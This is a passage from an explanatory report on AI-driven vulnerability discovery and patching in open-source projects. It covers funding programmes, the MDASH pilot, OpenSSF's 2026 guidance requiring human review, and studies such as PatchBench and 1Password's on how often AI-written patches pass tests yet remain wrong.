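- a proposed patch, which can save hours even if the project merges something different
- test cases, which the project can keep so that the same flaw does not return unnoticed

They should also say how they used AI and accept that some projects do not want AI-generated code or analysis. Aniszczyk and colleagues write that "fixes are more important than findings."

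Of these, the proof of concept probably helps most at projects like curl, where maintainers spend most of their effort assessing reports. A maintainer can run it and see the program misbehave, even if that does not prove a security problem. A patch is harder to check, and AI-written patches are often wrong. The eBook suggests that finders should have an AI write both, so soon neither will show that the sender has made an effort.

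### The grant and Project Glasswing

On 17 March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money, which is meant to help maintainers handle security findings with tools that fit how their projects already work. It is a large sum for Alpha-Omega, which by then had made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million in total. But Michael Winser, the fund's co-founder, wants to bring AI security help to "hundreds of thousands of projects", and the money would come to only $125 each for even 100,000 of them.

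It is unclear what the grant has paid for so far. The announcement names no recipients and gives no timetable. Two months later, the eBook, which links to the announcement, still described getting AI tools and paid usage to maintainers as work in progress.

The funders belong to five corporate groups, all of which sell AI models or tools built on them. One objection is that they profit when people use AI to search for bugs, while volunteers read the results unpaid. Stormy Peters of AWS came close to admitting this in the announcement, writing that "the same advanced models creating these challenges can also solve them". On this view, the grant is partly a way to spread the funders' products.

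Kroah-Hartman said that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem AI tools were causing, but added that OpenSSF had the resources to help many projects with triage. Each member of the Linux Foundation's Akrites coalition must lend it between one and ten engineers in addition to paying a fee.

The foundations respond to this objection by saying that maintainers need the same tools as the people sending the reports. Steve Fernandez, who manages OpenSSF, said the aim was to give maintainers the tools and standards to prevent problems. Aniszczyk and colleagues argue that most maintainers lack access to the models that finders use, and that AI could help them remove duplicates and triage incoming reports. This is a good argument for giving maintainers access, but it leaves open who should pay once the grant is spent. The eBook warns that even experienced users can quickly use up a budget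 on a single task.

Project Glasswing is an attempt to give maintainers access to the restricted model. According to the eBook, the Linux Foundation's role is to help maintainers get the model, share what the first group learns and publicise what they find and fix. Aniszczyk and colleagues do not say that the foundation runs the programme or decides who may join. They report that patches from it were already reaching projects by May. Akrites, which has Anthropic as a partner, also plans to take in vulnerabilities that Glasswing members find and pass them on to maintainers.

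### A trial of checking first

In a pilot, GitHub and its owner Microsoft instead had their own staff check AI findings before any maintainer saw them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how this reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects. The pilot resembled the checking of AIxCC's bugs, but on a larger scale.

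The pilot was named after MDASH, a Microsoft scanning system. According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), MDASH uses more than 100 specialised AI agents to look for bugs, debate the findings and try to prove that an attacker could exploit them. In May, Microsoft reported that the system had found all 21 bugs planted in a test program, with no false positives. In the pilot, however, people still had to discard most of the AI's findings because they were duplicates or invalid.

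The Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 reports in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) that GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates, then seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out a fix before reporting it. This took about two days per project. The projects included the image-processing library ImageMagick and Netty, a Java networking framework.

The 99 reports were clearly better for the maintainers than the raw findings would have been. At the eBook's rate of one to eight hours each, the reports would have taken them 99 to 792 hours, while even 2,000 findings would have taken 2,000 to 16,000 hours. The actual time for the reports may be lower, since an ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a report usually took 30 to 60 minutes and that the checked reports made the work much more efficient.

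Checking the reports still took a lot of work. If two days means 16 working hours, the team spent 96 hours on the six projects, or about an hour per report. If all seven researchers worked throughout, each report took nearly seven hours of labour. That is within the range the eBook gives for maintainers, but here Microsoft's staff did the work. All six projects had already received support from GitHub's fund for open-source security, so they were not among the neglected projects that most need help.

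By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported vulnerabilities (56 percent), about the same as the 58 percent in FuzzingBrain's own tally, although the two counts cover different periods and projects. The pilot had no comparison group that received unchecked reports, so it cannot show how much checking improved the fix rate.

Only 14 of the fixes had reached users in an official release. A Netty maintainer said finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended on the maintainers' limited time. In Stenberg's experience at curl, however, assessment takes longest, which suggests that projects need different kinds of help.

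## The 2026 advice that people must review AI-written fixes

On 20 October 2026 OpenSSF released a free guide, *Finding and Fixing Software Vulnerabilities Using AI*, which Wheeler wrote with contributors from two OpenSSF working groups. The guide is for developers who want to fix their own software and outside researchers who want to help them.

### What OpenSSF asks for

The guide has four parts. In the first two, a project decides how to use AI and then prepares for it, for example by setting up a sandbox and writing a threat model. In the third, the project looks for possible flaws, takes in reports from outsiders, removes duplicates, and validates and triages the rest. It then writes fixes, verifies them, reports, releases and deploys, and starts again. The last part covers prevention, including evaluating every pull request.

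OpenSSF's rule for patches is "Always require automated test suites and human peer review before merging." Its reason is that AI often patches a symptom instead of the cause, breaks nearby features or introduces new security problems.

The rule is looser than line-by-line review. It doesn't specify how closely the reviewer must read and, unlike the advice quoted in the 2025 guide, doesn't call for them to understand the code, so a hurried maintainer could satisfy it with a quick look.

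The rule also makes no exception for simple fixes, although OpenSSF expects AI to do much better on them. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* describes a simple fix as one confined to a single line or a few adjacent lines, and says AI can be especially good at these once it has been told what to fix. AI is weakest when a full repair is complex. Reviewers can't tell from a patch's size whether the flaw needed only a simple fix, because an AI may respond to a complex flaw with a one-line check.

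### How a wrong patch passes the tests

In *PATCHISLAND*, Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) call a patch "plausible" if it compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's tests. A plausible patch that is still wrong is called semantically incorrect.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, describe a real case in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. When a program calls a function with 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into one array. The part of mruby that runs the program counts the arguments to know which form to expect. For one kind of assignment the compiler used the wrong limit and left 15 arguments unpacked. In simplified Python, the flaw looks like this:

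```python
def pass_arguments(args):
    if len(args) > 15:           # wrong: should be >= 15
        return [args]            # pack into one list
    return args

def read_arguments(count, slots):
    if count >= 15:
        return list(slots[0])    # expects a packed list
    return slots
```

With fifteen numbers, the second function tries to unpack the first number as if it were a list, and the program crashes. In mruby, which is written in C, the same mistake makes the program read memory it should not. The correct repair is to change `>` to `>=` in the first function. An AI agent instead added a check at the point of the crash, which in the simplified version amounts to this:

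```python
def read_arguments(count, slots):
    if count >= 15 and isinstance(slots[0], list):
        return list(slots[0])
    return slots
```

The crash is gone, and the project's tests pass unless one of them makes a call with exactly fifteen arguments, beginning with a list. If a program makes such a call with `[1, 2]` as the first argument, the function returns `[1, 2]` and drops the other fourteen without an error. The agent also guarded only one of several mruby routines that read arguments, so an attacker could still trigger the bad memory read through another.

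### The evidence

Diecks wrote that 20 to 40 percent of the 630 patches in the manual review were semantically incorrect, and credited the OSS-CRS team. The review comes from Team Atlanta's blog post *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, written by some of the OSS-CRS researchers, and isn't in the OSS-CRS paper.

Team Atlanta gave ten combinations of coding agent and model the same 63 crashes from the AIxCC final. The models were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 Codex, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent had up to three attempts at a crash, with automatic checks after each attempt. The researchers then reviewed the results by hand and found that 145 of the 630 (23 percent) were patches that had passed every check but were wrong. The 20 to 40 percent figure is the range across the ten combinations for the share of patches that passed the checks but were wrong, counting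 only patches that passed, so Diecks's wording is slightly off.

The most common fault, found in 55 patches, was a change to the program's normal behaviour, such as an early return that skipped later steps. Another 38 patches treated the symptom rather than the cause, and 28 had a check that was too weak. Each combination ran only once, so small differences between them mean little. But the researchers build patching systems themselves, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate how often such systems fail.

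Shen and colleagues built a harder test from 213 flaws in 32 C and C++ projects. They kept only flaws whose real repair lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, so that an agent could not locate the repair just by following the report. They also moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and altered the surrounding code, because about a quarter of the agents' patches on an older benchmark were near copies of the historical fix. A patch counted as correct only if it withstood many variants of the crashing input, passed the project's tests, and gave the same output as a repair the researchers had checked by hand when both were run on harmless inputs.

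| Agent | Model | Stopped the original crash | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | both of the above | 92.0% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 29.6% |

These are six of the eleven agents tested. All eleven failed on the same 67 tasks (31 percent), and the best agent solved only 61.5 percent even when the spending limit was raised from $5 to $25 per task. About half of Codex's plausible but wrong patches were local checks near the crash, as in mruby. Buttercup stopped an overflow in the network library nDPI by deleting the whole block of code that contained it. The 59.2 percent figure is slightly too high, since a manual review found that 7.1 percent of the Codex patches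 that passed left part of the cause in place.

Wheeler cites these figures in the guide but describes the tasks only as "a variety of vulnerabilities in C/C++ code". Agents would probably score higher on an ordinary mix of flaws, many of which a developer can fix at the point in the code where the program crashes.

Newer models do better. On the AIxCC crashes, Zhang and colleagues found that 38 percent of the plausible patches Claude Code wrote with a 2025 model were wrong (20 of 53), compared with about 20 percent for the best combinations in February 2026. In PatchBench, OpenHands scored 42.3 percent with GPT-5 and 58.2 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. There seem to be no comparable results yet for models released since. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tests the newer Claude 5.5 models, but on reviewing ordinary patches to the web framework Django, not on writing security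 fixes.

### The dispute over the 1Password study

Wheeler also relies on a study by the password manager company 1Password that found much lower success rates. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel, Chrome and the mail server Exim. They chose only vulnerabilities whose actual fixes were too recent to be in the models' training data and involved several files, functions or code paths.

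Each model made 540 attempts per flaw, using nine prompts and three ways of working. Some prompts contained wrong information on purpose, to imitate a developer who has misunderstood the bug. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the model appeared to look up the real fix, which left 6,080. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results:

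- 26.0 percent of the patches removed the vulnerability without changing the program's behaviour or adding a security problem.
- 20.1 percent removed it safely but changed something else, for example by rejecting valid input.
- 53.9 percent left the vulnerability in place, added a new one, or both.

The 53.9 percent is therefore not simply the share of patches that failed to fix the flaw. The grading is also a weak point, because the same two models graded the patches, with people reviewing cases where the models disagreed. The models could compare each patch with the real fix, but a study that finds AI unreliable at patching should not depend so much on AI to judge patches.

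Trail of Bits published a critical review in September. According to Wheeler's summary, the review found that some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and that the researchers had used only the default reasoning settings. It also found that 2,634 of the 3,067 patches it counted (86 percent) blocked the exploit supplied with the task.

Trail of Bits has a stake in this. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a partnership with OpenAI to find and fix flaws in open-source projects with AI. The partnership produced 64 pull requests in its first week. Mierczuk and colleagues had used two of the partnership's patches as an example of what goes wrong.

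The 86 percent and 26 percent figures are compatible because blocking one exploit is much easier than fully repairing a vulnerability, as the Trail of Bits review acknowledges. In Spring AI, a Java framework, user input could reach a component that runs expressions as code. Both models often escaped certain characters in the input, which stops the known attack but may let a differently written one through. The correct fix was to replace the component with a restricted version. PatchBench shows a similar gap. Averaged over all agents, 83.1 percent of patches stopped the original crash, but only 45.3 percent of tasks were solved.

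The criticized prompts explain only part of the low score. In its October update, 1Password reports that 31 percent of patches were clean when the models received only correct information, and 15 percent when they received wrong information. It is unclear whether the reasoning settings also affected the score. 1Password concedes that its constraints may have held the models back, and Shen and colleagues also used only medium reasoning effort.

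Other critics objected to the lack of a human baseline. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* points out that the paper lets readers check human fixes in only two code bases, and that the first human fix was defective in both. Two cases are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that people write bad patches too. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, lists arithmetic errors and missing references to earlier research, and calls PatchBench more rigorous.

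Wheeler notes that news summaries often didn't mention that 1Password tested only complex vulnerabilities. The title of a podcast interview, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), also leaves this out. PatchBench is the better guide for a maintainer deciding how carefully to read a patch, though it too provides little information about simple fixes.

### The case for less human review

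One way to reduce the work of review is to have several agents patch the same flaw and let a model choose the patch most likely to be correct. Team Atlanta tried this on patches it had already reviewed by hand. The model's choices matched or beat the best single agent, and three candidates generally worked as well as ten. Team Atlanta suggests the method works because a clean repair stands out beside one that only suppresses the crash. OSS-CRS now includes the method, and Diecks promotes it as a key benefit.

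Selecting among candidate fixes can't help if they are all wrong. Even a perfect selector choosing among all eleven PatchBench agents would have solved only 146 of the 213 tasks (69 percent). *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes experiments in which several automatic filters reduced manual review but also threw away correct fixes.

Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, announced in July that Google's OSS-Fuzz would automatically attach patches to its reports of memory flaws in C and C++ projects. CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, writes the patches. Google withholds them from projects that restrict AI code, and any project can opt out. Google checks that each patch compiles, stops the crash and does not break the functionality tests.

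Those are essentially the checks that Team Atlanta's 145 wrong patches passed. Google's engineers also read each patch, but only as a temporary measure during the beta phase. If they stop, the maintainer may be the first person to read the patch. That would still comply with OpenSSF's rule, but it would move the review work from Google's staff to volunteers.

Better automatic checks could do some of the reviewer's work. Shen and colleagues found that comparing a patched program's output on harmless inputs with that of a verified repair caught many wrong patches that their other tests had missed. A maintainer has no verified repair and can only compare the program's output before and after the patch, which does not work when the fix is supposed to change that output.

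A formal proof can cover inputs that no test tries. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz. But a proof covers only the property being proved, so a patch that deletes a useful feature could still satisfy a proof of memory safety.

Another argument for less review is that known flaws stay unfixed while patches wait for review. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), almost none of the many vulnerabilities Glasswing had found by June had been patched, although the post calls the data fishy and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. OpenSSF warns that attackers already use AI to find vulnerabilities. A partial patch that blocks a known exploit is better than nothing, but it shows attackers where to look,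 and the project may close the report while the flaw remains.

Even Anthropic, which sells one of the models 1Password tested, told 1Password that domain experts should be the final reviewers, given what models can do now. It also said verification should rely on running the patched program instead of just inspecting the code.

### What a review costs

Mierczuk and colleagues argue that using AI on complex vulnerabilities may waste reviewers' time. A reviewer often needs to understand the code at least as well as someone who could have written the fix to be confident that a complex patch is correct. At a success rate of 26 percent, the reviewer would have to review about four patches to find a good one. Each attempt cost between two and three dollars on average, not counting the time spent confirming that the patch was correct.

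Wheeler quotes this argument in the guide, but also co-wrote the eBook in which Aniszczyk and colleagues ask finders to send a proposed patch with their reports. That request fits poorly with the argument when a flaw is complex, because a finder who follows the eBook will often send a wrong patch, and the maintainer may need as long to discover the error as to write a correct patch.

Some maintainers do want patches. Chin and colleagues write that the maintainers of FFmpeg, a widely used video library, criticised Google for reporting valid bugs without fixes. CNCF, which produced the eBook with OpenSSF, also asks finders for a tested example fix in *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026). But it warns them that the final fix may look quite different, because maintainers know the code better and can direct a model to a better fix.

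If the patch is only an example, the maintainer can learn from it without verifying that it is correct, but it may still point to the wrong cause. Wrong information halved the models' success rate in 1Password's tests, and nobody has measured how much it misleads maintainers.

Human review is not fully reliable either. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an experiment in which Le and colleagues had five professional developers judge each of 189 patches. All five agreed on only 62.4 percent. If all patches were equally hard and the developers judged independently, an error rate of only about 9 percent per developer would produce that figure. A maintainer would probably do better, since these developers did not maintain the projects.

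Finders could make their patches easier to review by also explaining the cause of the flaw. In the mruby case, if the report had identified the compiler's wrong limit, the maintainer would have seen at once that a patch to a different part of the program could not fully fix the flaw.
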